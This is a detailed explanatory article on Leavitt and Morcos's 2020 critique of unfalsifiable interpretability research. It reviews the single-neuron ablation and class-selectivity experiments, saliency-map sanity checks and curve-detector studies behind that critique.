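# Leavitt and Morcos's 2020 critique of unfalsifiable interpretability research

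## How researchers read and deleted single neurons before 2020

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* is a position paper that Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos of Facebook AI Research published in October 2020. Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Leavitt and Morcos argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition, especially on striking pictures and neurons with an easily named meaning, and too rarely stated hypotheses that an experiment could refute. One of their two case studies was a dispute from the preceding three years over whether the neurons that people find easiest to understand are the ones a network depends on.

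### Units and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The output is the unit's activation. The most common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero. In image networks, a unit usually corresponds to a feature map, a grid of activations produced by applying one small filter at every position in the image. Researchers average the grid to get a single number per image.

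A layer of 256 units therefore describes each image with 256 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 256-dimensional space. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of units, and a single unit is the direction with only one nonzero weight. A layer may also hold information in a distributed representation, which means the information is in the joint activity of many units and cannot be read from any one of them.

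### What a single neuron seems to mean

Researchers had two common ways of finding out what a unit responds to. The simpler one was to run many images through the network and pick those that activated the unit most. The other, feature visualisation, computes a new image. It starts from random noise, uses derivatives to find which small changes to the pixels would raise the unit's activation, makes those changes and repeats. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, preferred the second method for many purposes because it helps to separate the features that activate a unit from those that merely tend to appear with them in photographs. Without constraints, such as shifting or rotating the image slightly at each step, the method produces mostly high-frequency noise.

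The researchers who made these pictures knew they could mislead. The computed image for one unit resembled the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah and colleagues generated several images that were made to differ from one another, some had no eyes. Judging by the photographs that activated it, the unit seemed to respond to fur texture in general, and one of those photographs showed a spoon of similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took such cases as a sign that neurons may not be the right units of meaning.

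In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested whether single units are easier to interpret than other directions in a layer's activation space. They compared the activation maps of 256 units in AlexNet, an early image network, with images in which people had labelled objects, parts, textures and colours, and counted how many distinct concepts matched some unit. When they replaced the units with randomly rotated directions in the same space, the count fell by 80%, although the rotated layer carried exactly the same information for classifying images. Units in that network were much easier to name than random directions, but a layer can lose most of its nameable units without becoming less useful.

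The best-known nameable unit came from a network trained on text. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. They then fed it film reviews from IMDB and examined its units at the end of each one. A single unit took clearly different values for positive and negative reviews. A simple threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Fixing the unit's value at 1 made the network write favourable reviews, and fixing it at −1 made it write mostly unfavourable ones.

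Results like this attracted people because a label such as "cat neuron" or "sentiment neuron" replaces thousands of numbers with one word. Such labels make it seem possible for a patient enough researcher to understand the whole network by labelling its units one at a time. This approach assumes that the network's performance depends on the labelled units.

### The selectivity index

To test the assumption, researchers needed a number for how specialised a unit is. Morcos, then at DeepMind, and his co-authors borrowed one from neuroscience. Class selectivity compares a unit's average response to its favourite class of inputs with its average response to all the other classes. In the form that Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, later used, the index is

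SI = (μmax − μ−max) / (μmax + μ−max + ε)

Here μmax is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ−max is its mean activation across the remaining classes. The constant ε, which they set at 10⁻⁷, only prevents division by zero when a unit never activates. A unit with a mean activation of 0.9 for cats and 0.3 across the other classes has an index of (0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

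The index does not measure how much information a unit carries about its input. For example, a unit that responds at 0.9 to five of ten classes and at 0 to the other five separates the two groups perfectly, but its index is only about 0.38, lower than that of the cat unit above. The index also does not measure feature selectivity, which is a unit's preference for some property of the input, such as a curve, whether or not that property identifies a class.

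### Deleting units

Researchers tested individual units by ablation. They recorded a trained network's accuracy or loss (the error score that training minimises) on a set of examples, then held one unit's activation at zero for every input, left all the weights unchanged, and measured again. The drop in performance counted as the unit's importance. They then restored the unit and moved on to the next. In cumulative ablation, the deleted units stayed deleted, so the damage built up.

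Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, applied this to a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. In the convolutional networks, they deleted whole feature maps. They chose zero as the fixed value after finding that holding a feature map at its average activation did more harm.

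Their first finding was that networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy much faster under cumulative ablation than networks trained on true labels. Memorisation also seemed to matter when the labels were unshuffled. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks of identical design, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst.

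The second finding started the dispute. Across the units of the digit network, the rank correlation between class selectivity and the damage from deletion was 0.095, close to zero. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to be less important. Most of that negative relationship came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and importance were unrelated. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods built on highly selective units, or on computing the ideal input for a unit, might mislead. They also said they had not measured feature selectivity and did not know whether the result would apply to it. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018), DeepMind's plain-language account by Morcos and Barrett, omits that qualification. It says that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

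### Conflicting results

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, objected to judging a unit's importance by overall accuracy. They deleted units from AlexNet and from an 18-layer network, trained on ImageNet or on photographs of 365 kinds of place, and recorded accuracy for each class separately. Deleting an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. The average barely moved because a loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by about 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about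 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect.

Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes after a deletion will always show some damage, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the deletions with randomly rotated directions. They found that the worst-hit class lost less accuracy than when they deleted units. They also confirmed the earlier finding that a unit's selectivity did not predict its effect on overall accuracy, but found that it did predict how much accuracy the worst-hit class would lose. Selectivity was less good at predicting which class that would be. A classifier that used the units' selectivity scores named the right one 38% of the time, which is far above chance. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reported similarly mixed results, with some units important to most classes, some to particular classes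 and some to none.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) offered a different explanation in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. They expected deleting one unit at a time to reveal little, because most networks have more units than they need, so they ranked the units and deleted many in order. Their networks were fully connected and trained to classify digits, pictures of clothing or CIFAR-10 images, and they averaged each result over 35 or 50 separately trained copies. They measured selectivity by how much a unit's responses to one class differed from its responses overall. When they ranked all the units of a network together, they found, like Morcos and colleagues, that high selectivity did not predict importance. When they ranked each layer separately in networks with ReLU units, deleting a layer's most selective units generally did more harm than deleting units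 at random.

Amjad and colleagues called this a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Units in early layers respond to general features and have low scores, but all later layers depend on them. Units in later layers have high scores, but many duplicate one another, so pooling the layers makes low scores look important.

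The paradox explains only part of the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues had also computed layer-by-layer correlations for their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and found no positive relationship. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales the activations in each layer, may explain some of the rest. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues found a weak link between selectivity and importance whenever they used batch normalisation.

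Studies of language networks also gave mixed results. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained several translation networks on different data and ranked each unit by how closely its activity matched that of some unit in another network. Deleting the top 50 units, 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for a translation's overlap with a human one, by 15 to 20 points. Deleting the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Leavitt and Morcos later cited the study as evidence that deleting units selective for linguistic features does more damage than deleting less selective ones. But the 15-to-20-point drops came from a ranking that takes no account of linguistic meaning. When Dalvi and colleagues instead deleted units in order of their usefulness for identifying parts of speech or word meanings, translation quality fell less than when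 they started from the top of the first ranking, but more than when they started from the bottom.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested the sentiment neuron in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They trained classifiers on the units of the network that Radford and colleagues had released, with and without that neuron. On short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test set, accuracy was 91.76% with all units, 91.87% without the sentiment neuron and 88.52% with that neuron alone. On the longer IMDB reviews, the corresponding figures were 92.28%, 91.77% and 91.46%. They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets were more accurate than the sentiment neuron on the Stanford reviews.

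These numbers correct an inference in the original study. Radford and colleagues concluded that one unit held almost all the information about sentiment, because all 4,096 units did barely better than that one alone. But the small gap shows only that the other units add little to it, and they may hold much of the same information. It still takes about 100 other units to match this one, which is remarkable. Donnelly and Roegiest also removed the neuron from the inputs of a newly trained classifier but left it in place inside the language network, so their result does not affect the earlier finding that fixing the neuron's value changes the text the network writes.

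### Why deletion cannot settle the matter

Part of the difficulty is redundancy. If two units carry the same information, deleting either one may do no harm, and an experimenter who tests them in turn will wrongly conclude that neither matters. Units can also be informative only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two on-off units where the class depends on whether exactly one of them is on. Together the units determine the class, but neither reveals anything about it alone, so any score computed for one unit at a time will rate both as worthless.

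The effects of deleting neurons also do not simply add up. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives an example in which intervening on one neuron of a language network changed the sentiment it assigned to a sentence, but intervening on that neuron and two or three others together did not. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes neurons that at first contributed nothing to an output, or worked against it, but began to support it as the experimenters suppressed other neurons more strongly. The measured damage therefore depends partly on how the remaining neurons respond.

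Leavitt and Morcos set out the deeper objection in *Selectivity Considered Harmful* in March 2020, and it would remain even if every unit were unique. Training adjusts all of a network's weights together, with every unit present. If deleting a unit afterwards does damage, that shows this particular trained network used the unit, but not that a network has to develop such a unit to do the task or benefits from having one.

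Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to identify English parts of speech from the units of a translation network, and it reached 93.5% accuracy. When they silenced all but the 10% of units it relied on least, its accuracy fell to 15.8%, but a new classifier trained on those same units reached 80.6%. The units had carried information about parts of speech, but the first classifier had learned to rely on others. To test whether a whole network needs selective units, researchers would similarly have to discourage selectivity during training, as Leavitt and Morcos did by adding a term to the training loss.

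## Training networks to have more or fewer class-selective neurons, 2020 onward

Leavitt and Morcos presented these training experiments at the ICLR conference in 2021, in an expanded version of *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. Using the added term to discourage class-selective units should lower accuracy if networks need those units, raise it if selectivity hinders the network, and leave it unchanged if selectivity is only a by-product of learning.

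### The selectivity regulariser

Image classifiers ordinarily train by minimising cross-entropy, an error score that is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term, the selectivity regulariser:

loss = −Σc yc log(ŷc) − α μSI

Here yc is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, and ŷc is the probability the network gives to class c. μSI is the network's mean selectivity index, and α is a number the experimenter chooses. When α is negative, selective units increase the loss, so training lowers selectivity. A positive α has the opposite effect, and setting α to 0 gives ordinary training. The method works because the index is differentiable, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change to any weight would affect the index.

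The mean is taken in two steps, first over the units in each layer and then over the layers:

μSI = (1/L) Σl (1/U) Σu SIu

L is the number of layers and U the number of units in layer l. Averaging within each layer first keeps the later layers, which have more units, from dominating the result. Suppose one layer has 64 units with an average index of 0.2 and another has 512 units with an average of 0.6. Pooling all the units gives 0.56, which mostly reflects the larger layer, while averaging layer by layer gives 0.4. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer because each of its units represents one class and has to be selective.

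Leavitt and Morcos trained ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They also trained two convolutional networks, ResNet20 and a version of VGG16, on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 copies that started from different random weights. The conference version added the larger ResNet50.

### What happened to accuracy

Without the regulariser, ResNet18 had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and classified 51.57% of the test images correctly. Leavitt and Morcos found that at α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Every value they tried between −0.1 and −2.5 improved accuracy. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was back to its level without the regulariser. Below −3.5, accuracy fell steadily. ResNet50 gained about one percentage point of accuracy.

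Reducing class selectivity did not improve the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks, but lowered it only slightly. In ResNet20, a 2.5-fold reduction had no effect on accuracy, and a 20-fold reduction, which nearly eliminated selectivity, lowered it by about two percentage points. VGG16's accuracy fell by half a point when selectivity was reduced to a fifth of its original level and by about one point when it was reduced to a tenth.

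These results are good evidence that the networks did not need most of the class selectivity they normally learn, but weaker evidence that selectivity was harmful. Many training penalties improve accuracy on new images by making it harder for a network to fit the peculiarities of its training set, and this effect could explain part of the gain in ResNet18. A comparison with an unrelated penalty of similar strength would help show how much of the gain came from reducing selectivity itself.

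Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy even at the smallest positive value tested, α = 0.1, and by α = 5 accuracy was about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos checked whether something other than selectivity caused the drop. In ResNet20, strong rewards left many units dead, meaning that they no longer responded to any image. Replacing ReLU with a variant that lets units recover removed all the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed. A unit can also get a high selectivity index by responding to only a handful of images, but at α = 0.7, when ResNet20 had already lost five percentage points of accuracy, most of its units still responded to more than 80% of images.

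One plausible reason for the damage is that early layers need features that many classes share, such as edges, and rewarding units for preferring one class discourages those features. Rewarding selectivity in only the first three layers lowered accuracy, which fits this explanation. But rewarding it in only the last three also lowered accuracy, even though class-specific units ought to be most useful there, so the explanation is incomplete.

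The penalty's effect also depended on depth. Applying it to only the first three layers improved ResNet18's accuracy and barely affected ResNet20's. Applying it to only the last three improved ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point at best and lowered ResNet20's. Class selectivity therefore seems less necessary in early layers than in later ones.

### Had the selectivity only moved?

The regulariser measures units one at a time, so a network might satisfy it without losing any selectivity. For example, in a network that sorts cats from dogs, one unit might have a mean activation of 1.1 for cats and 0.9 for dogs, and another the reverse. Each has an index of only 0.1, but subtracting the second from the first gives +0.2 for cats and −0.2 for dogs, so the network is still selective along a direction that combines the two units.

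Leavitt and Morcos tested for this with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method that compares the activity of two networks on the same images. It finds weighted combinations of units in one network that correlate with combinations in the other. If one layer is a rotated or rescaled version of another, the CCA distance between them is zero. Even networks trained in the same way differ because they start from different random weights, so Leavitt and Morcos first measured the distances among the 20 networks trained with the same negative α, and then the distances between those networks and 20 trained without the regulariser.

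The regularised networks were further from the ordinary ones than from each other, in ResNet20 at every penalty strength tested and in ResNet18 at every strength except the weakest. The gap widened as the penalty grew. If the penalty had only rotated the representation, the two sets of distances should have been similar, so the test rules out a simple rotation. It does not identify what changed, and a network could reorganise its representation in many ways while keeping class-selective directions.

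In their other check, they searched each layer for those directions, using optimisation to find a new set of axes, all at right angles to one another, that maximised the average selectivity index. They chose the axes on one set of images and measured selectivity on another. They treated the result as an upper bound on the selectivity that any such rotation could recover. As the penalty grew stronger, the average bound fell in both ResNet18 and ResNet20, so the networks had lost selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units.

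The evidence is weakest in the last two convolutional layers, where the bound hardly changed however strong the penalty was. Leavitt and Morcos suggested that the regulariser may have less effect so close to the output. This is to be expected, because a ResNet's output scores are weighted sums of the averaged activity in its last convolutional layer. To classify well, the network must have directions in that layer that separate the classes. The experiment therefore shows that single units near the output need not be very selective, but it doesn't show that the network can work without class-selective directions there.

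The bound is also an imperfect measure. The optimisation might have missed the best set of axes, and because it maximised average selectivity across all axes, a few highly selective directions among hundreds would have had little effect on the result.

An easier way to lower the index is to raise a unit's response to every image by the same amount. Raising the means from 0.3 and 0.1 to 1.3 and 1.1 cuts the index from 0.5 to about 0.08, although the difference between the classes is unchanged. In the conference version, Leavitt and Morcos controlled for this by repeating the training with a penalty on d′, which measures how well a unit's responses separate classes relative to their spread and is unaffected by a constant shift. The results were similar.

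### Corrupted images and adversarial attacks

In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos used the same regulariser to test whether class selectivity affects how well a network copes with altered images. Networks with less class selectivity did better on naturalistic corruptions, the sort of degradation a photograph might suffer by accident, but worse against adversarial attacks, in which an attacker uses the network's gradients to find a small change to the pixels that will make it fail.

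Leavitt and Morcos also measured how many dimensions of a network's internal activity changed when an image was altered. Lower selectivity spread the change over more dimensions for both kinds of alteration, but the increase was larger for adversarial attacks. This suggests a possible link between selectivity and vulnerability, but does not explain why the extra dimensions would help an attacker.

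If more selectivity protects a network against attacks, it is not simply a defect that training should remove. But in their position paper, published the same month, Leavitt and Morcos cited only the improvement on naturalistic corruptions, to support the view that learning class selectivity can impair a network.

### The first epoch of training

The 2020 experiments did not explain why networks learn class selectivity if they do not need it, a question Leavitt and Morcos raised in the discussion section of the conference version. They returned to it with three other researchers in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), which tracked selectivity as ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet set. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch (one complete pass through the training images).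 Over the next few epochs it fell and settled at a lower level in the early and middle layers, but it stayed high in the last group of layers.

To test whether the early peak mattered, they applied the regulariser to the early and middle layers at different times. At α = −20, a much stronger penalty than the ones that had helped in 2020, networks penalised from the start learned markedly less well than ordinary ones. When the same penalty began after one to five epochs, networks did almost as well as those trained without it. The networks penalised from the start did not recover when training continued to 60 epochs with the penalty on. Smaller versions of ResNet also did worse when the penalty began at the start than at epoch 5.

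Ranadive and colleagues concluded that class-selective units in early and middle layers are left over from a brief period when they help the network learn. Early in training, the activity of the first and last layers was unusually similar, as one would expect if the network were behaving almost like a single linear function. They suggested, while acknowledging that this was speculative, that units in early layers might then supply crude class information that later layers could use directly until the network learned something better.

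Deletion experiments gave the idea some support. Removing the most selective units from the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later. But removing units at random did even more damage at every stage, so those layers never depended most on their selective units.

The study qualifies the 2020 result without reversing it. A mild penalty of α = −1, the strength that had worked best for ResNet18, made little difference to ResNet-50 even when applied from the first step. A strong penalty that started later did little harm, which supports the original claim that a trained network can manage with far less selectivity in its early and middle layers. In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos also concluded that networks do not need to learn class selectivity to perform well, but the later experiments suggest that they may need it for a short time during training.

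Even that conclusion may be too strong. When Ranadive and colleagues applied the strong penalty for only the first four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so missing the early peak delayed learning but did not permanently damage the network. Early training is also sensitive to many other disturbances, such as wrong labels, and these experiments do not establish how much of the harm came from losing selectivity.

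### A curve detector scores near zero

These experiments concern class selectivity, not feature selectivity, but Leavitt and Morcos concluded more broadly from them that researchers should be cautious about explaining networks through the properties of single units.

A unit can specialize in a visual feature and still score near 0 on the class selectivity index, the measure used in these experiments. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the online journal *Distill*, describes units in an image network that respond to curved lines. When one of these units fires strongly, the image reliably contains a curve, but curves appear in wheels, cups, snakes and faces. If such a unit had a mean activation of 0.5 for every class, its selectivity index would be 0. If its mean activation were 0.55 for one class and 0.5 for the others, the index would still be only about 0.05.

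The regulariser would put almost no pressure on a network to remove a unit that detects a feature shared by many classes. A network trained at α = −1 could be full of curve, texture or colour detectors and still have a very low mean selectivity. The penalty might even favour such units over ones that respond to whole objects. The 2020 results are compatible both with a network in which nearly every unit has a clear meaning and with one in which almost none does.

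Leavitt and Morcos discussed a 2018 study by Jumpei Ukita, who found that image networks whose units were more selective for edge orientation tended to generalise better, and that deleting strongly orientation-selective units hurt accuracy more than deleting weakly selective ones. They described orientation as a less abstract feature than class and accepted that the study showed some types of selectivity to be important. Their warning is therefore well supported for "cat neurons" in image classifiers, particularly outside the last layers, but largely untested for the units that interpretability researchers were describing by 2020.

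### Training for readable units

A more direct test of the broader claim would be to train a network so that its units are easy to read, without tying them to classes, and measure how this affects performance. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did something close to this at OpenAI. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each part of the model after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit was therefore connected to only a few others, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many units.

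To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do it when they held everything else at its average activity. In a sparse model, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

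In the quotation-mark circuit, one readable unit responded to any opening quotation mark, and another was positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model used the first unit to find where the string began and copied the second unit's value to choose the closing mark.

Gao and colleagues also studied a circuit that determined how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Interpreting individual units had thus led to a falsifiable claim about behaviour. However, the researchers had chosen the three circuits they studied in detail because they looked simple, and in harder tasks concepts were still partly spread over several units.

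For a model of fixed size, making the weights sparser made the circuits smaller and easier to read, but made the predictions worse. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, partly because current hardware and training methods suit dense networks. Gao and colleagues thought it unlikely that sparse models would ever match the most capable models. Larger sparse models had smaller circuits and made better predictions, but keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult.

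As in the 2020 experiments, pushing a network towards units that people find easier to interpret made it less capable for its size. But the methods were very different. Leavitt and Morcos rewarded units for preferring one class, while Gao and colleagues restricted connections and let the model learn its own features. Their result suggests that a network can carry out a task using readable units, although much less efficiently, but it does not show that ordinary networks rely on such units.

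*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether single weights, rather than whole units, have a meaning that people can state and check. The tests covered one of OpenAI's sparse code models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed in the sparse models, but not in the dense ones.

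## The October 2020 paper and its first reception

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos moved from reporting their own experiments to criticizing practices across the field. They argued that researchers often assumed, without checking, that a method shows something real about the model and that the few examples presented represent the phenomenon they illustrate. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) and Lipton (2018) had already called for more rigour, mostly about what interpretability means and what it is for. Leavitt and Morcos focused on how researchers test their claims.

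### Intuition in high dimensions

Leavitt and Morcos opened with the example of the Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. In one dimension most values lie near the centre, and in two dimensions the distribution looks like a smooth hill. In 10,000 dimensions, contrary to what these cases suggest, almost all points lie in a thin shell far from the centre, which they compared to a soap bubble. If each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the squared distance from the centre is a sum of 10,000 terms that average 1, so the distance is close to √10,000 = 100. More than 99% of points lie at a distance between 98 and 102. The density is still highest at the centre, but the region around it has so little volume that it contains hardly any points.

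A network layer with hundreds of units is also a high-dimensional space, so the example is a fair warning, but it does not show that any particular intuition about networks is wrong. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to check each intuition before building on it, not to give up intuition. They wrote that an intuitive method is preferable to an unintuitive one if the two are otherwise equal.

Leavitt and Morcos named five obstacles. The main one was a shortage of falsifiable hypotheses, meaning claims for which researchers state in advance what result would show them to be wrong. The second was the appeal of visualisation, because a striking picture can make people feel they understand something even if it is inaccurate. The third was that researchers often didn't check whether what they measured, such as a property of a single neuron, affected the network's behaviour.

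The fourth obstacle was a lack of quantification. Nobody can inspect pictures for every model, image and training setting, so researchers have to choose which to look at, and they may choose those that fit their expectations. Finally, many researchers offered explanations meant to help people but didn't run controlled experiments to see whether they did.

### Saliency maps

The first case study concerned saliency maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which parts of an input mattered to a network's output. Most methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a network classifies a photograph as a cat, the map might highlight the ears, and a viewer would conclude that the network recognised the cat by them.

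Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had shown in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that gradient maps can miss an input that matters. In a network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), for example, raising x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. But at x = 2 a small change in x doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and a gradient map would mark x as irrelevant.

The most damaging evidence came from Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map which explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They tested this by replacing the trained weights with random ones and, separately, by training the network on shuffled labels. Leavitt and Morcos reported that many of the methods produced nearly identical maps after these changes. Many maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector,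 a filter that marks outlines in an image and does not use the network.

Together with the randomisation tests, the maps' resemblance to the output of an edge detector suggests why people had found the maps so convincing. Gradient-based methods tend to emphasise edges, which people also find important, so a map can look sensible even if it contains almost no information about the model. The resemblance would not be conclusive by itself, since a network might really rely on outlines. Some methods passed the tests, but passing would not prove a map accurate, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

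Two user studies tested whether the maps helped people. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) found that saliency maps did not make people better at predicting how a network would answer questions about pictures. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that the maps only slightly improved people's predictions of an image network's output on new images. Leavitt and Morcos suggested that the maps may fail to help because they look meaningful but have little to do with the model. That is plausible, but an accurate map could fail too, since knowing which parts of one image a network relied on may not let a person predict what it will do with the next.

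The saliency map case study is the stronger of the two because the claim under test was clear, the randomised network was an obvious comparison, and many widely used methods failed. The failures also mattered in practice, since researchers had applied saliency maps to medical images, including chest X-rays.

### Pictures of neurons

The second case study was about single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos wrote that a picture of what activates a neuron encourages people to assume that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network.

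To show how the first can fail, they borrowed an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random noise, which look like television static. A method that computes the neuron's ideal input may produce a plain grey square. If the neuron's response follows the probability density of the noise, it peaks where every pixel has its average value. Real noise images lie far from that point, in a thin shell like a soap bubble. With 10,000 pixels of variance 1, they are about 100 units away.

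Leavitt and Morcos described the noise images as the ones the neuron responds to most strongly, but the neuron in this example responds even more strongly to the grey square. That response is misleading about what the neuron does in practice, because the neuron would almost never receive the square as input.

Labelling a neuron by its selectivity avoids that mistake but still makes the other two assumptions. To assess those, Leavitt and Morcos relied on the deletion studies and their own training experiments. They concluded that class selectivity in single neurons may be "a red herring" for understanding how networks function, and recommended studying distributed representations instead.

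The paper advised researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses, to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, to quantify, and to test explanations on people. Leavitt and Morcos cited *GAN Dissection* (2019) as a model of good practice. In that study, Bau, Zhu and colleagues identified sets of units in an image-generating network and manipulated them to control whether features such as windows or people appeared in its pictures. The example fits poorly with the advice to look beyond single neurons, because the experiment relied on finding units with a nameable meaning.

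### From a very weak hypothesis to a strong one

Leavitt and Morcos ended by improving an example hypothesis in four steps. The "very weak" version was that feature-selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function. Nobody could refute it, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.

The "weak" version was that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This is falsifiable because a search might find none, but finding some would prove little. Such neurons could arise by chance or exist without the network depending on them.

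The "average" version of the hypothesis was that if feature selectivity is necessary for the highest test accuracy, then deleting feature-selective neurons should lower accuracy. This addresses cause and effect but lacks a comparison. Deleting any neuron might lower accuracy, so the hypothesis could pass even if selectivity played no role.

The "strong" version compared two predictions, using curves as the example feature. If selectivity in single neurons is necessary, deleting a curve-selective neuron should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, in proportion to how selective the neuron is. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a curve-selective direction, meaning a weighted combination of several neurons, should do more damage than removing single neurons. Removing a direction means subtracting the part of the layer's activity that lies along it.

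This is an improvement because it specifies for which images performance should drop and by how much, and gives a prediction for the rival view. But Leavitt and Morcos also wrote that the two experiments separate necessity from sufficiency, which doesn't follow. Earlier in the same paper, they had repeated their objection that deleting single neurons after training can establish neither, and that objection applies equally to deleting directions.

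Testing whether curve selectivity is necessary would require discouraging it during training, as the regulariser did for class selectivity. To test whether it is sufficient, an experimenter could silence every neuron in the layer except the curve-selective ones and see whether the network still recognised round objects. Morcos presented the same four hypotheses at a conference tutorial in June 2021. His slide for the strong hypothesis no longer lists the separation of necessity and sufficiency as an advantage, and it gives "Verbose" as the only disadvantage.

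The comparison between neurons and directions is also uneven. A layer's neurons are only a few of its infinitely many directions, so a researcher who searches for the most damaging direction can always find one that does about as much damage as the worst single neuron, and often more. A direction that combines ten curve neurons may also carry more of the layer's activity than any one of them, and removing more activity tends to do more damage. A fair test would choose the directions in advance and compare them with random directions that carry the same amount of activity.

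### *Zoom In* and the curve detectors

Researchers at OpenAI had already put a lot of work into neurons that respond to curves. In March 2020, seven months before the position paper, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying networks as biologists study cells, one small part at a time. It made three claims, which it called speculative: that networks consist of understandable features, that the weights between features form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. Most of its examples came from InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet.

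In the October preprint of their position paper, Leavitt and Morcos write that many single-neuron methods make claims "based solely on visualization or qualitative properties", and follow this with a long list of works that includes *Zoom In*. That description of *Zoom In* is inaccurate. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain units detect curves, and only the first two depend on looking at pictures: images computed to activate the units contain curves, and so do the ImageNet photographs that activate them most. They also drew artificial curves and found that the units responded near the expected orientation and only weakly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated a photograph that activated one unit, that unit's response faded and the unit for the next orientation responded instead.

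The other three arguments came from the weights. Olah and colleagues traced how earlier line and curve detectors feed into each unit, with positive weights arranged along the shape of the curve. They found that later units for circles, spirals and other rounded shapes use the curve detectors as one would expect. Finally, they set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and its units behaved much like the originals.

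The seven arguments use several kinds of evidence, and some of the results could easily have come out the other way. If the units had responded to straight lines as strongly as to curves, the explanation would have failed. But none of the seven measures how much the network's classifications depend on the curve detectors. Even the argument from later units shows only that those units receive the curve detectors' signal. The criticism holds on this point, because Leavitt and Morcos wanted hypotheses about network function.

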